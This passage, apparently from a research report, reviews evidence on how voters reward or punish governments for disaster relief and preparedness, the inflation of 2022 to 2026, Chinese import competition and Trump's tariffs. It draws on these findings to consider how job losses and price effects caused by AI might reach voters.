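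Other surveys find less enthusiasm for prevention than Gilens and colleagues did. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino 2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino treat this as a sign of public reluctance, while Gilens and colleagues see it as a sign of support. Gilens and colleagues have the better case, since preparedness received about 3 percent of federal disaster spending from 1985 to 2010. Still, a nearly even split shows weaker support for prevention than 69 percent of the public putting it first. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, because preventing a disaster sounds better than preparing for one, and dividing a budget reminds respondents that victims will need help anyway.

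Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had lived through disasters did not support preparedness more than others did. But respondents who read that more preparation could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than those who did not. In a second experiment, respondents considered a dam that would prevent $20 million in flood damage. Average support on a 100-point scale was 63 when the dam cost $14 million and only about 68 when it cost $2 million.

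Politicians seem to misjudge what voters want from disaster spending. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to voters on preparedness than on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the same study found that people wanted their state to spend about six times as much on each, while legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

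The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the study, adds that legislators favor relief because they assume it will help them win re-election. The county results suggest that this assumption is correct, even if legislators misjudge what voters want. Correcting that misjudgment may therefore change little unless legislators also find a way to make prevention visible to voters.

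Limited evidence suggests that voters can reward spending on disaster preparedness. In the late 1990s, a FEMA program called Project Impact gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote share rose 1.9 points more in counties with these grants than elsewhere. They caution that other differences between the counties could be responsible.

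### Droughts, sharks and blind retrospection

Voters who reward relief are judging something the government did, but some political scientists suspect that voters also punish incumbents for the disaster itself, whether or not anyone in office could have prevented it. The best-known example of this behavior, called blind retrospection, comes from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people in the summer of 1916. Tourists stayed away, leaving resorts on the shore with vacancy rates of 75 percent. *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (Achen and Bartels 2018) defends an estimate that President Woodrow Wilson's vote that November fell by about 3 points in the four shore counties compared with the rest of the state.

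Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, tested the idea on all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by about half a point in the county where it happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. They then ran the New Jersey analysis in 396 ways, varying choices such as which counties counted as affected. The loss was smaller than the original estimate in 91 percent of these versions and not statistically significant in 74 percent. They also compared coastal and inland counties in 593 state-level results from presidential elections with no recent fatal attack, and found a statistically significant difference in 27 percent of them.

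Achen and Bartels reply that most shark attacks are irrelevant to their argument because few involved the conditions present in 1916, when local losses were heavy, publicity was wide and people explicitly blamed Wilson for failing to solve the problem. They also defend leaving out Essex County, where the local Democratic boss had opposed Wilson in 1912. They add that coastal counties can swing for many reasons, and that this does not prove sharks had no effect.

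A vote swing along the New Jersey shore is weak evidence for any particular cause, and the main analysis covers only 20 counties, too few to settle much. The case is still debated, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) re-examined the same election.

Achen and Bartels studied droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century and found that voters usually punished incumbents for them, though the effect varied a lot between elections. But Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage had only a small negative effect on the vote between 1988 and 2004, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

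Voters don't always act blindly when they punish an incumbent after a disaster. Fowler and Hall cite an argument by Scott Ashworth and colleagues that voters can learn from a disaster how well officials had prepared. If so, voters could also encourage prevention by punishing officials who failed to prepare. Gilens and colleagues describe a survey in a large city that had flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most respondents had a view on whether government policies had left their neighborhood more or less prepared, and those views were linked to opposition to the mayor.

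*The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Taheri Hosseinkhani, 2025) found that disasters can help incumbent mayors. The study used city and year fixed effects to analyze US mayoral elections from 1989 to 2021. Incumbents gained about 6 points when a disaster struck in the three months before the vote, but earlier disasters made no clear difference. Turnout fell by 1.4 points on average after a disaster in the year before the election, so some of the gain may have come from angry or displaced residents not voting.

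The size of the gain is hard to believe because the data record disasters by state, so a city in Texas counts as hit even if the flood was at the other end of the state. Taheri Hosseinkhani argues that this makes the estimate conservative. But if only a quarter of the cities counted as hit had been affected, and the others saw no change, mayors in the affected cities would have gained about 25 points. The direction of the effect is more plausible. It also fits the relief results better than it fits blind retrospection, since mayors gain votes when they are seen handling an emergency, whereas blind retrospection predicts that voters would punish them for the disaster.

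### Paying now to protect jobs later

A government that expected AI to eliminate jobs could spend money in advance, for example on retraining people while they still have work. But it would have trouble getting credit for the layoffs it prevented, because voters wouldn't see them. A bookkeeper who changes roles before her old one disappears may think of it as an ordinary career change. The savings might also come years later, under another president. Compensation after a layoff, like disaster relief, reaches a particular person who knows why the money has arrived. If voters behave as they did in the counties Healy and Malhotra studied, a government would gain more votes by waiting for the layoffs and then sending checks.

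Public support for prevention may carry over less well to layoffs caused by AI. Gilens and colleagues suggest that Americans back disaster spending partly because disasters can strike anyone, which makes people less inclined to ask whether the victims deserve help. People are more likely to ask this about layoffs, because employers choose them, shareholders may gain from them, and some voters will think the worker should have learned new skills. Majority support for building levees is therefore weak evidence that most voters would support retraining bookkeepers.

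Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that information about past losses can raise support for preparedness without requiring people to judge difficult predictions. People in a river town have that information from the last flood, but for an occupation that AI has not yet disrupted there are only forecasts, and experts disagree about them. The estimate of $15 saved per dollar spent comes from flood control and similar programs, so it does not show whether retraining pays for itself.

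AI may also eliminate jobs without a single event like Hurricane Katrina. A hurricane does its damage at a known time and place, and it can lead voters and legislators to pay for prevention for a year or two. When employers cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled, there is no such event to prompt that spending. Relief is also harder to provide, because someone has to decide who lost work to AI and who lost it for another reason.

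Protecting workers could, however, be easier than protecting towns in one respect. A levee protects a whole town, but a government could give each worker insurance that replaces part of their lost pay if they move to a lower-paying job, and send them a yearly statement of what it covers. Workers would have a private benefit they could see before they lost anything. Whether voters would reward this is unknown, because almost none of the preparedness money in Healy and Malhotra's data went to individuals.

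## Inflation and the defeat of governments, 2022 to 2026

Most incumbent governments lost votes after the inflation that followed the Covid-19 pandemic, and many lost office. Almost everybody loses a little when prices rise, but few people lose their livelihood. Governments tend to escape blame for other losses spread this thinly, so by the same reasoning they should have survived inflation too.

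### The losses of 2024

More than 1.5 billion people voted in 2024, according to The Signal (2025), a current-affairs publication. Incumbents lost vote share in all 12 developed Western countries that held national elections, by a record average of about 7 percent. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Financial Times analysis that found no comparable year in almost 120 years of records.

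Whether every governing party lost in 2024 depends on which elections one counts. The Financial Times, quoted in Browne's *The year of governing precariously* (2024), referred to ten major countries. A wider count by 538, ABC News's election-analysis site, found that the incumbent party gained ground in Finland, Mexico, Moldova and the Dominican Republic. But 538 also found, as Good Morning America's *Democrats aren't alone* (2024) reports, that incumbent parties lost seats or vote share in more than 80 percent of the democracies that voted that year.

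*Incumbents are losing around the world, not just the U.S* (Nguyen, 2024) found that incumbents had lost the presidency or the prime ministership in 13 of 18 large economies that had held elections since 2022. One of the 13 was Indonesia, where the popular outgoing president had backed a rival party's candidate, so voters there were hardly punishing him.

These governments had other troubles besides inflation. Britain's Conservatives had been through a series of scandals, and nearly 700,000 Brazilians had died of Covid-19 by the time Jair Bolsonaro lost in 2022. The political scientist Steven Levitsky told Fortune (2024) that voters had removed incumbents in 40 of 54 elections in Western democracies since 2020, a period that began before prices rose sharply. The four governments that gained ground in 538's count had campaigned heavily on security issues such as gang violence or the threat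 from Russia, which suggests that another issue can displace prices as a concern for voters.

### How much of the loss inflation explains

The longest cross-country comparison, *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes* (Federle, Mohr and Schularick, 2024), covers 365 elections in 18 advanced economies since 1948. It measures inflation surprises, the gap between actual inflation and the forecast made a year earlier. A surprise of 10 percentage points raised the vote share of extremist and populist parties by 1.7 points at the next election. The increase was 2.8 points when real wages grew more slowly than average and 1.3 points when wages made up for the shock, according to the Kiel Institute's summary of the study, *Inflation shocks strengthen extremist and populist parties in elections*. The study also found some evidence that incumbents lost votes, but the estimates were imprecise.

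*Donald Trump gained 2024 votes in areas where inflation was worse* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by the political scientist Patrick Flavin, who compared US counties using estimates of what a family of four needs to live on. Where these costs rose one standard deviation faster, a typical difference between counties, Trump gained an extra 0.07 to 0.15 percentage points. The link was stronger in poorer counties. But Flavin measured the change in costs from 2023 to 2024, after most of the inflation had happened.

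*An inflation puzzle of the 2024 election*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, covers a longer period and finds an even weaker link between local inflation and votes. Kamala Harris lost about as much ground in counties where housing costs had risen much faster since 2019 as in other counties, and the same was true of food prices between 2019 and 2022. The group suggests that voters may see inflation as either too high or not a problem, with little in between.

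Local comparisons can't show how much inflation mattered nationally. If rising prices had reduced the Democrats' vote share by three points in every county, because people everywhere had seen the same news and campaign ads, a comparison of counties would show no effect. *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?* (Riaño and Trebbi 2026) offers another reason for the weak results. In its county data from 2021 to 2024, falling real wages predicted Republican gains better than inflation did, although inflation was still separately associated with the presidential vote. Voters in a county with fast-rising prices would then have had less to punish if their pay had risen faster.

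A different problem with surveys is that people who dislike a government tend to report higher inflation. Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg (2025), in *Inflation and Incumbent Support*, avoided this with an experiment on 3,002 Americans in the days before the 2024 election. They asked some respondents first about how much prices had risen and then about the Biden administration, and reversed the order for the others. Being asked about prices first lowered average approval from 4.7 to 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Approval among Republicans didn't change, since 63 percent of them already gave the lowest rating. Among Democrats, the share giving the highest rating fell from 25 to 17 percent.

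The experiment shows that attention to inflation hurt the incumbent, but it does not show how many votes the incumbent lost as a result, because many respondents in the comparison group had surely been thinking about prices all year. Aytaç and colleagues also found that the effect was large in regions where prices had risen by about 22 percent over four years and close to zero where they had risen by about 19 percent. A three-point gap seems too small to make that much difference, and with so few regions to compare, something else about them may explain it.

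The 2022 midterms are the main evidence against a large effect. Inflation peaked at 9.1 percent that summer, but Mutz and Mansfield, cited by Aytaç and colleagues, found that people with worse views of inflation were no more likely to abandon the Democrats. *Persuadable voters decided the 2022 midterm* also finds that views of the economy explained little of the vote. Abortion mattered more, after the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to it that June.

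Inflation very probably cost governments votes in 2024, but none of this research reliably estimates how much of their losses it caused. The timing is also odd, and the Kent Clark Center's *Do Voters Hate Inflation?* asks why the backlash came in 2024, when inflation had mostly returned to normal, rather than during the spike.

### Why people notice rising prices

One answer to the timing question is that voters look at the level of prices, while economists look at the inflation rate. US inflation had fallen to 2.4 percent by the 2024 election, but groceries and rent still cost more than in 2020. Healy and Lenz found that people weighed the years of a president's term more evenly when they were shown total growth over the term. Anyone who remembers what eggs used to cost already has a rough idea of the total price increase. Recency bias therefore protects a government less from an old price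 rise than from an old recession, because shoppers still pay the higher prices every week.

People also assign responsibility for prices and pay differently. The economist Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed Americans in December 2023 and January 2024 about why they dislike inflation. Their main complaint was lost purchasing power (Stantcheva 2024, *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?*). But they rarely saw the raises they received during inflation as an adjustment for it, and instead credited their job performance or career progress.

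When voters credit raises to their own work but blame the government for higher prices, their votes are affected even if nobody is worse off. Suppose a worker's pay rises by 5 percent while prices rise by 4 percent, and she holds the government half responsible for the economy. If she judged the government on her real income, it would get credit for half of the 1 percent gain, a score of +0.5. If she credits the raise to her own work and holds the government half responsible for prices alone, its score is 0 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = −2.

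She may also have the facts wrong. According to Axios' *Getting over high inflation is going to take some time* (2024), 80 percent of Stantcheva's respondents said prices systematically rise faster than wages, although average wages had outpaced inflation in 2023. The median respondent thought inflation was 5 percent when it was about 3 percent.

Republicans in the survey mostly blamed President Biden for inflation. Many Democrats also blamed him, about as often as they blamed corporate greed. Parties can shift this blame. In an experiment on the 2022 elections summarized by PoliSciData, a message blaming government spending reduced support for Democratic candidates, while one blaming corporate greed reduced confidence in Republicans' ability to handle inflation.

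Unemployment directly affects far fewer people than inflation does. OPB's *Why high prices toppled Democrats* (2024) notes that Barack Obama won re-election in 2012 with unemployment at 7.7 percent. Two elections can't prove a rule, but the contrast with the Democrats' defeat in 2024 is a reason to doubt that job losses from AI would move votes as inflation did.

### The US midterms of November 2026

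Trump won in 2024 after promising to bring prices down. Two years later, his party lost both the House and the Senate. Inflation over the previous 12 months was 3.7 percent, up from 3 percent when Trump's second term began, according to *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (Boak, 2026), an Associated Press report on a survey of more than 100,000 voters. Unemployment was 4.2 percent and the stock market had risen by more than 10 percent that year.

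In the 2026 midterms, roughly 90 percent of voters told pollsters that living costs had been a major or crucial influence on how they voted for Congress, and about 6 in 10 of those voters chose the Democrat running for their House seat. Because nearly everyone gave that answer, it is little help in identifying who changed sides. The breakdown by hardship in PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) is more informative. In Texas, about 2 in 10 voters said inflation had caused their family severe hardship, and three quarters of them voted for the Democratic Senate candidate. He also won a majority of the larger group reporting moderate hardship.

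Some of these voters would have opposed Trump's party anyway and described their finances more negatively because they opposed it. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, regardless of inflation.

### Whether voters could tell a global shock from a decision

Inflation rose in most of the world at about the same time after the pandemic. Nguyen cites a Pew Research Center analysis of 44 countries, in almost all of which the average inflation rate at least doubled between early 2020 and early 2022. Governments still had some influence on inflation. *One Global Shock, Many Inflation Paths* (Imam and Poghosyan 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines why the surge led to widely different inflation across countries. Biden's pandemic spending may have added to American inflation, but countries that spent less also had large price shocks and angry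 voters.

The price rises of 2025 and 2026 are easier to trace to a politician. Trump imposed tariffs without the approval of Congress, and the Supreme Court later ruled them illegal. In February 2026 he launched a war with Iran, which disrupted oil shipments and drove up the price of gasoline. Governments in other countries may lose votes over the resulting price rises even though they did not start the war.

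Surveys suggest that Americans noticed the difference. *Most Americans blame Trump for high prices as midterms approach* (Colvin and Sanders 2026) reports that in September 2026, 65 percent of adults blamed Trump's policies for high prices more than factors outside his control. In October 2022, when inflation was much higher, only 44 percent had blamed Biden's policies. Among voters at the polls, about two-thirds said Trump's policies had fueled inflation, while about half had said the same of Biden's in 2022. A Trump voter in California told Colvin and Sanders that much of the inflation under Biden "was outside of his control", while tariffs and the war were things Trump had been "directly involved in".

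Party loyalty still shaped the answers, with 67 percent of Republicans saying outside factors were more to blame. Disappointment probably added to the blame, since about 7 in 10 Americans said Trump had handled the cost of living worse than they expected. Voters may also have blamed him for too much. Inflation was already 3 percent when he took office, so his decisions may account for less than a point of the 3.7 percent rate, or for more if inflation would otherwise have kept falling.

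The Democrats lost in 2024 even though voters assigned blame for inflation fairly accurately. Under the formula, a government can lose as many votes when voters hold it partly responsible for a very large price rise as when they hold it mostly responsible for a smaller one.

Trump's main reply was to blame Biden. By May 2026 few Americans agreed. In a poll reported by Morris (2026), 41 percent blamed Trump for the high cost of living and 16 percent blamed Biden. Trump also told a rally in Iowa that "prices are coming way down". After the election he conceded that the war had raised gasoline prices "a little bit short-term" but said he would do the same again, because Iran had been seeking nuclear weapons.

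The White House had made a more detailed argument in *Inflation Across Conservative and Liberal States and Metro Areas* (2025). The paper found higher inflation in states that Trump had lost in 2024 and attributed such gaps to state and local conditions and policies, such as limits on housing supply. These differences could explain why rents rise faster in one state than in another, but not why inflation rose nationally after Trump took office.

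The election gave Democrats control of Congress, which could restrain a president on tariffs, but Boak cautions that this does not guarantee lower inflation. Trump cannot run for president again, so losing votes is less of a threat to him. The 2024 result also suggests that voting out the party in power may not bring lower inflation. Voters angry about prices elected a candidate who had campaigned on widespread tariffs, and inflation was higher two years later.

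### Which effects of AI could reach voters as prices

Higher electricity bills are the effect of AI most likely to influence voters the way inflation does. Almost every household pays for power every month. In an October 2025 poll reported in the Daily Herald's *From groceries to gas, Americans say they’re spending more under Trump*, about 6 in 10 Americans said their utility costs had risen over the past year. But a bill doesn't show how much of an increase comes from data centers and how much from fuel, a hot summer or repairs to the grid. Voters could therefore punish whoever is in office for higher bills without connecting them to AI, which would give politicians little reason to change AI policy.

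Higher device prices would have a similar but weaker effect. If demand from AI companies made computer chips scarce, phones and laptops would cost more, but most people buy these only every few years and may think they are paying more for a better model.

Job and pay losses from AI would lack most of the features that made inflation so damaging to governments. Shoppers see higher prices on their receipts every week, but nothing similar shows workers a vacancy left unfilled or the raise they would have had without AI. People in Stantcheva's surveys who credited raises to their own performance might also blame themselves when a raise doesn't come, though the surveys did not test this. In November 2026, about half of voters called high prices crucial to their vote, compared with about a quarter for AI.

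AI could also lower some prices, such as those for legal advice or translation, but governments are unlikely to get much gratitude for that. Stantcheva's respondents overestimated inflation and credited themselves for their raises, so voters might notice higher electricity bills but not cheaper services.

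## Imports from China and American voters

Inflation reached almost every American household within two years, whereas competition from Chinese imports did its damage over most of a decade, mainly in places that made goods such as furniture, textiles and home electronics. Economists and political scientists have studied this slow loss of jobs more closely than any other, partly because they can compare places it hit hard with places it barely touched.

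US manufacturing employment fell by 19 percent between October 2000 and March 2007 (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections*). Two-thirds of the drop before the Great Recession came in the first two years. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* attributes about a quarter of the decline between 2000 and 2007 to China. That quarter would be roughly 800,000 jobs, since the country had about 17 million factory jobs in 2000. The 2001 recession and automation explain much of the rest, though workers often blame trade for jobs lost to machines.

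Imports from China surged after Congress granted the country permanent normal trade relations in October 2000. In the 1990s, the United States charged the same low tariffs on Chinese goods as on goods from members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), an average of 4 percent. But the president had to renew this treatment every year, and Congress could refuse. If it had, tariffs would have jumped to rates dating from 1930, which averaged 34 percent. The 2000 law made the existing low rates permanent once China joined the WTO in December 2001, so companies could move production there without worrying that tariffs would rise. China's own economic reforms also made its factories much more productive. Its share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010.

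Voters would have had trouble holding anyone responsible for the law. Bill Clinton backed it, members of both parties voted for it, and Clinton left office three months after it passed. Most of the job losses came under George W. Bush.

### How researchers isolate the effect

Towns that lost factories differ from other towns in many ways, so a simple comparison of how they voted would be misleading. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*, instead estimated how much Chinese competition each place faced, based on the industries it had before the surge. They divided the country into commuting zones, groups of neighboring counties that share a labor market. The exposure of zone j is

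Exposureⱼ = Σₖ (Lⱼₖ / Lⱼ) · ΔIPₖ

Lⱼₖ / Lⱼ is the share of the zone's workers who were in industry k in 2000. ΔIPₖ is the growth in US imports from China in that industry, as a percentage of the American market for its products in 1991.

Suppose two counties, each with its own labor market, have 10 percent of their workers in factories. In the first county, 6 percent of workers make furniture and 4 percent process food. In the second, 2.5 percent make furniture and 7.5 percent process food. Furniture imports from China grow by $6 billion, or 15 percent of the $40 billion furniture market. Food imports from China grow by $4 billion, or 1 percent of the $400 billion food market.

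First county: 0.06 × 15 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.94

Second county: 0.025 × 15 + 0.075 × 1 = 0.45

The first county's exposure is 0.49 points higher, although the two counties have equally large manufacturing sectors. Among real congressional districts, the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure was also 0.49 points. Autor and colleagues controlled for the size of the manufacturing sector, so their results come from differences in what factories made, as in this example.

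Imports can also grow for reasons that help American factories. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture from both China and North Carolina, so a county that makes furniture could have high exposure and plenty of work. To remove this effect, Autor and colleagues used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland) as an instrument, a variable related to American imports from China that should affect American votes only through those imports. An American housing boom would not make Germans buy more Chinese furniture, but better Chinese factories would sell more furniture everywhere.

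The researchers first predicted each zone's exposure to Chinese imports from China's exports to eight other countries and the zone's industries ten years earlier. They then related votes to this predicted exposure, which leaves out import growth that came only from American demand. The method works less well if demand rose in all nine countries at once. House prices rose in several of them in the early 2000s, including Spain and Australia, and such a shared rise in demand could make the estimated harm too small.

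### Toward the Democrats, then toward the Republicans

Che and colleagues instead measured exposure by how much tariffs could have risen before Congress removed that threat. For each industry, they calculated the gap between the 1930 rate and the normal rate, then averaged the gaps across each county's workers. Congress set the old rates in 1930, so they could not have been a response to the decline of particular industries after 2000. They then tested whether votes changed more between the 1990s and the years after 2000 in more exposed counties than in less exposed ones.

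They found that moving a county from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure raised the Democratic share of the House vote by 2.2 points. The gain began in 2002, peaked in 2008, faded after 2010 and disappeared by 2016. They found a weaker effect in Senate elections and none in presidential ones.

Che and colleagues' explanation is that voters chose the party more likely to restrict trade. House Democrats cast 69 percent of their votes on trade bills in favor of freer trade in the Congress elected in 1998, under Clinton, but only 40 percent in the next Congress, under Bush. The Republican share rose from 70 to 80 percent. They also compared Democrats and Republicans who had barely won their seats, since their districts should be similar. Between 2002 and 2010, the Democrats were much less likely to vote for freer trade. The difference disappeared in the 2010s, after the rise of the Tea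 Party, a conservative Republican movement whose supporters were often hostile to trade agreements.

The 2.2-point effect disappeared when Che and colleagues did not control for county characteristics such as income, education and age. They argue that these characteristics were also changing how counties voted and would hide the effect of trade if left out. That is plausible, but the result is less certain than one that appears with or without controls.

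Autor and colleagues found that import competition from China helped Republicans win seats. Between 2002 and 2010, a district at the 75th percentile of exposure to that competition became 11.8 percentage points more likely to elect a Republican than one at the 25th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 23 points. Import competition had little effect on which party won seats until the 2010 election, but the Republican advantage then lasted through 2016.

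The Republican share of the House vote hardly changed, and may have fallen slightly. Republicans seem to have gained votes in competitive districts, while Democrats gained votes in districts that were safe for one party. Moderate Democrats lost the most seats. Conservative Republicans replaced them in counties with a non-Hispanic white majority, and liberal Democrats replaced them in other counties.

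The two studies conflict less than they seem. Che and colleagues compared elections after 2000 with those of the 1990s, while Autor and colleagues started from the 2002 election, when exposed counties had already begun moving toward the Democrats. When Che and colleagues applied both measures of exposure to the same years and places, they got similar results.

### Punishing the president's party or changing sides

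Voters hurt by imports could punish whichever party holds the White House, which would give every president a reason to care about these voters' jobs. Or they could leave one party for good, in which case the party they join could take them for granted and the party they left could give up on them.

In their national models, Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth (2016), in *Winners and Losers in International Trade*, found that the president's party lost votes when imports rose and gained votes when exports rose. They also compared counties, using data on which industries can trade internationally. The published version reports that the president's party gained votes in counties with many workers in high-skilled industries that can export, and lost votes in those with many low-skilled factory workers. The losses mattered especially in swing states.

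The House results are also consistent with voters punishing the president's party, since exposed places moved toward the Democrats under Bush and toward the Republicans under Barack Obama. But Autor and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2008, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.9 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, even though Republicans held the White House in 2008. The difference was about 1 point in 2016. Because Democrats were in office then, that result fits either punishment of the president's party or a move toward the Republicans.

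An earlier trade agreement gives stronger evidence that voters can leave a party permanently. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in January 1994, removed most tariffs on imports from Mexico. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2024) measured each county's vulnerability to Mexican imports from its industries in 1990, the tariffs that protected them and Mexico's strength in exporting the same goods. By 2000, employment in the most vulnerable quarter of counties had fallen by roughly 6 percent compared with the least vulnerable quarter, and few people had moved away.

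The counties most vulnerable to NAFTA, many of them in the South, had been the most Democratic in House elections, with a Republican vote share of 38 percent. Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2021) estimate in a working paper that NAFTA raised the Republican share there by about 4.4 points relative to the least vulnerable counties. By 2000, most voters in the vulnerable counties chose Republicans for the House. The shift was larger among white voters, especially men and people without a college degree, and among social conservatives.

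People angry about NAFTA joined the Republicans even though more Republicans than Democrats favored free trade at the time. Choi and colleagues cite the historian Timothy Minchin, who argues that many textile workers already agreed with Republicans on abortion and guns but voted Democratic to protect their jobs from imports. They lost that reason when Clinton pushed NAFTA through Congress. They had less reason to return to the Democrats when a Republican took office, because neither party now offered them protection and they preferred the Republicans on other issues.

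News coverage also made NAFTA easier to connect to a politician. Ross Perot won 19 percent of the presidential vote in 1992 after campaigning against it, and 38 percent of registered voters watched at least part of his televised debate about it with Vice President Al Gore. Choi and colleagues measured how much time the three network evening news programs spent on trade, imports and jobs from the 1980s to 2005, and found a substantial rise on all three only in 1992 and 1993. The law on trade with China got little attention, and its economic effects came when the September 11 attacks and two wars may have crowded out other news.

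Votes took longer to shift toward the Republicans after the China law than after NAFTA:

| | NAFTA | Trade with China |
|---|---|---|
| Congress approved it | November 1993 | October 2000 |
| Main job losses | From the mid-1990s | 2000 to 2007 |
| First shift in House elections | About 1994, toward Republicans | 2002, toward Democrats |
| Republican advantage | House majority in vulnerable counties by 2000 | More House seats from 2010 |

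The first reaction to NAFTA came within about a year, before most of the jobs had gone. In the American Economic Association interview *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024), Gavin Wright, one of Choi's coauthors, describes an immediate effect among people angry about the vote in Congress and a gradual one as the economic damage spread. With China, the first reaction came after two years of heavy job losses. The Republican gains came ten years after the law, when the surge in Chinese productivity was nearly over. To avoid those electoral losses, a party would have had to worry about an election ten years away.

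### Compensating workers

A government can keep trade open and compensate the workers who lose from it. Margalit (2011), in *Costly jobs*, tested whether this protects a president's votes. He matched every application for trade-related compensation to the US Department of Labor between 1996 and 2004 with layoffs and votes in 3,111 counties. Voters turned against the president more when local jobs were lost to foreign competition, especially offshoring, than when they were lost for other reasons. Between 2000 and 2004, this loss of votes was smaller in places where the government had certified more of the affected workers for aid.

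The aid came from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program that began in the 1960s and expanded in the 1970s. It offered income support, training, and help with the costs of looking for work and moving. To qualify, a group of at least three workers had to petition the Department of Labor within a year of losing their jobs. If officials agreed that trade was responsible, each worker had to apply separately through a local job center.

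Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached few of the people who lost work. Choi and colleagues estimated that, because of NAFTA, the most vulnerable counties lost 1.8 to 3.4 more jobs per 100 people than the least vulnerable. Petitions for aid rose by only about 0.13 per 100 people, or about 5 percent of the lost jobs, and certifications rose by half as much. The number of new disability recipients equaled less than 10 percent of the lost jobs. Choi and colleagues also cite Benjamin Hyman, who found that certification helped workers at first but that the gains faded within ten years.

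These numbers make it harder to believe that TAA alone reduced the vote against the president. Counties where workers won their petitions may also have had stronger unions or more helpful officials, which could have affected the vote. Margalit's data came from applications, so they missed workers who never applied. Still, his finding agrees with the disaster studies, in which relief payments to individuals won votes for the president's party.

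TAA lapsed on July 1, 2022, when Congress failed to renew it. The Department of Labor stopped certifying new groups of workers, although those it had already certified could keep their benefits. Letting a program expire carries little political risk. Most of the workers TAA would have helped had not yet lost their jobs, and Congress had held no vote to abolish it that an opponent could use in a campaign ad.

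House members became more likely to support protectionist bills when Chinese imports rose in their districts, according to research by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall that both Che and colleagues and Autor and colleagues cite. The effect was about twice as large in competitive districts as in safe ones. Through 2008, incumbents in exposed districts were no more likely to lose their seats, possibly because these votes had protected them. R. Douglas Arnold described this kind of anticipation, in which legislators change their behavior before voters punish them.

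Voters may have pushed for protection instead of compensation partly because economic losses can change which group people identify with. Autor and colleagues discuss a model by Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini in which globalization leads voters to identify less with their class and more with their nation or culture. Those who lose from trade then want more protection but less redistribution. If the model is right, large job losses could weaken support for programs that would help the people who lost their jobs.

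### Tariffs that won votes without restoring jobs

Donald Trump raised tariffs on imports from China and other countries in 2018 and 2019. By September 2018, the new tariffs covered more than 12 percent of US imports, according to Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024). China, Canada, Mexico, the European Union and others responded with tariffs on American exports. Farmers were among the worst affected, and the administration announced $12 billion in subsidies for them in the summer of 2018.

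*Help for the Heartland* (Autor, Beck and colleagues 2024) compares places by how much of their employment was in industries that American tariffs protected, foreign tariffs hurt or subsidies supported. The American tariffs neither raised nor lowered employment in the regions where the protected industries were located. Foreign tariffs reduced employment, mainly in agriculture, and subsidies offset only part of the loss. An updated version of the study (Autor, Beck and colleagues 2026) extends the results through 2023. Five years after the tariffs began, the American tariffs had still not raised employment or earnings in the protected regions, while the harm from foreign tariffs had faded.

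The tariffs still won Republicans votes. People in regions that the tariffs protected more became less likely to identify as Democrats, and more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and to elect Republicans to Congress. Foreign tariffs weakened this support only modestly.

The gains took time to appear. Blanchard and colleagues found that in the 2018 midterms, Republicans lost support in counties exposed to foreign tariffs and gained little from American ones. The American tariffs were only months old, and Trump was not on the ballot.

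Autor, Beck and colleagues think voters may have been expressing a sentiment such as loyalty or approval rather than rewarding an economic result. The 2025 version of their paper also considers solidarity, meaning that people may support a president who takes the side of workers in places like theirs even if they gain nothing themselves. Both parties had supported trade agreements for decades, so a tariff was a clear sign that somebody in Washington was on these workers' side.

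Some voters may also have believed that the tariffs were working. Trump talked about them constantly, and a steelworker who still had his job in 2020 could reasonably think that the tariff had saved it, because he couldn't see what would have happened without it. A tariff can therefore get credit for every job that survives, even if it does nothing for employment. Flood prevention, by contrast, can get too little credit, because levees often work without anyone noticing and few politicians talk about them.

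Voters could also treat the tariffs as evidence of Trump's priorities. If they thought he would fight for factory towns again, re-electing him could make sense even though his first tariffs had not created jobs. But voting on this basis gives a president little reason to check whether a policy works. The tariffs won votes without a measurable gain in employment, while a compensation program that reached few workers expired. A president who wanted the support of factory towns had a stronger incentive to announce new tariffs than to repair the program.

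The cost of a tariff can eventually reach voters in other ways, as it did in November 2026, when many blamed Trump's policies for high prices. That blame may limit a president's use of tariffs, but it does not lead voters to demand a policy that helps laid-off workers.

### Was trade really the cause?

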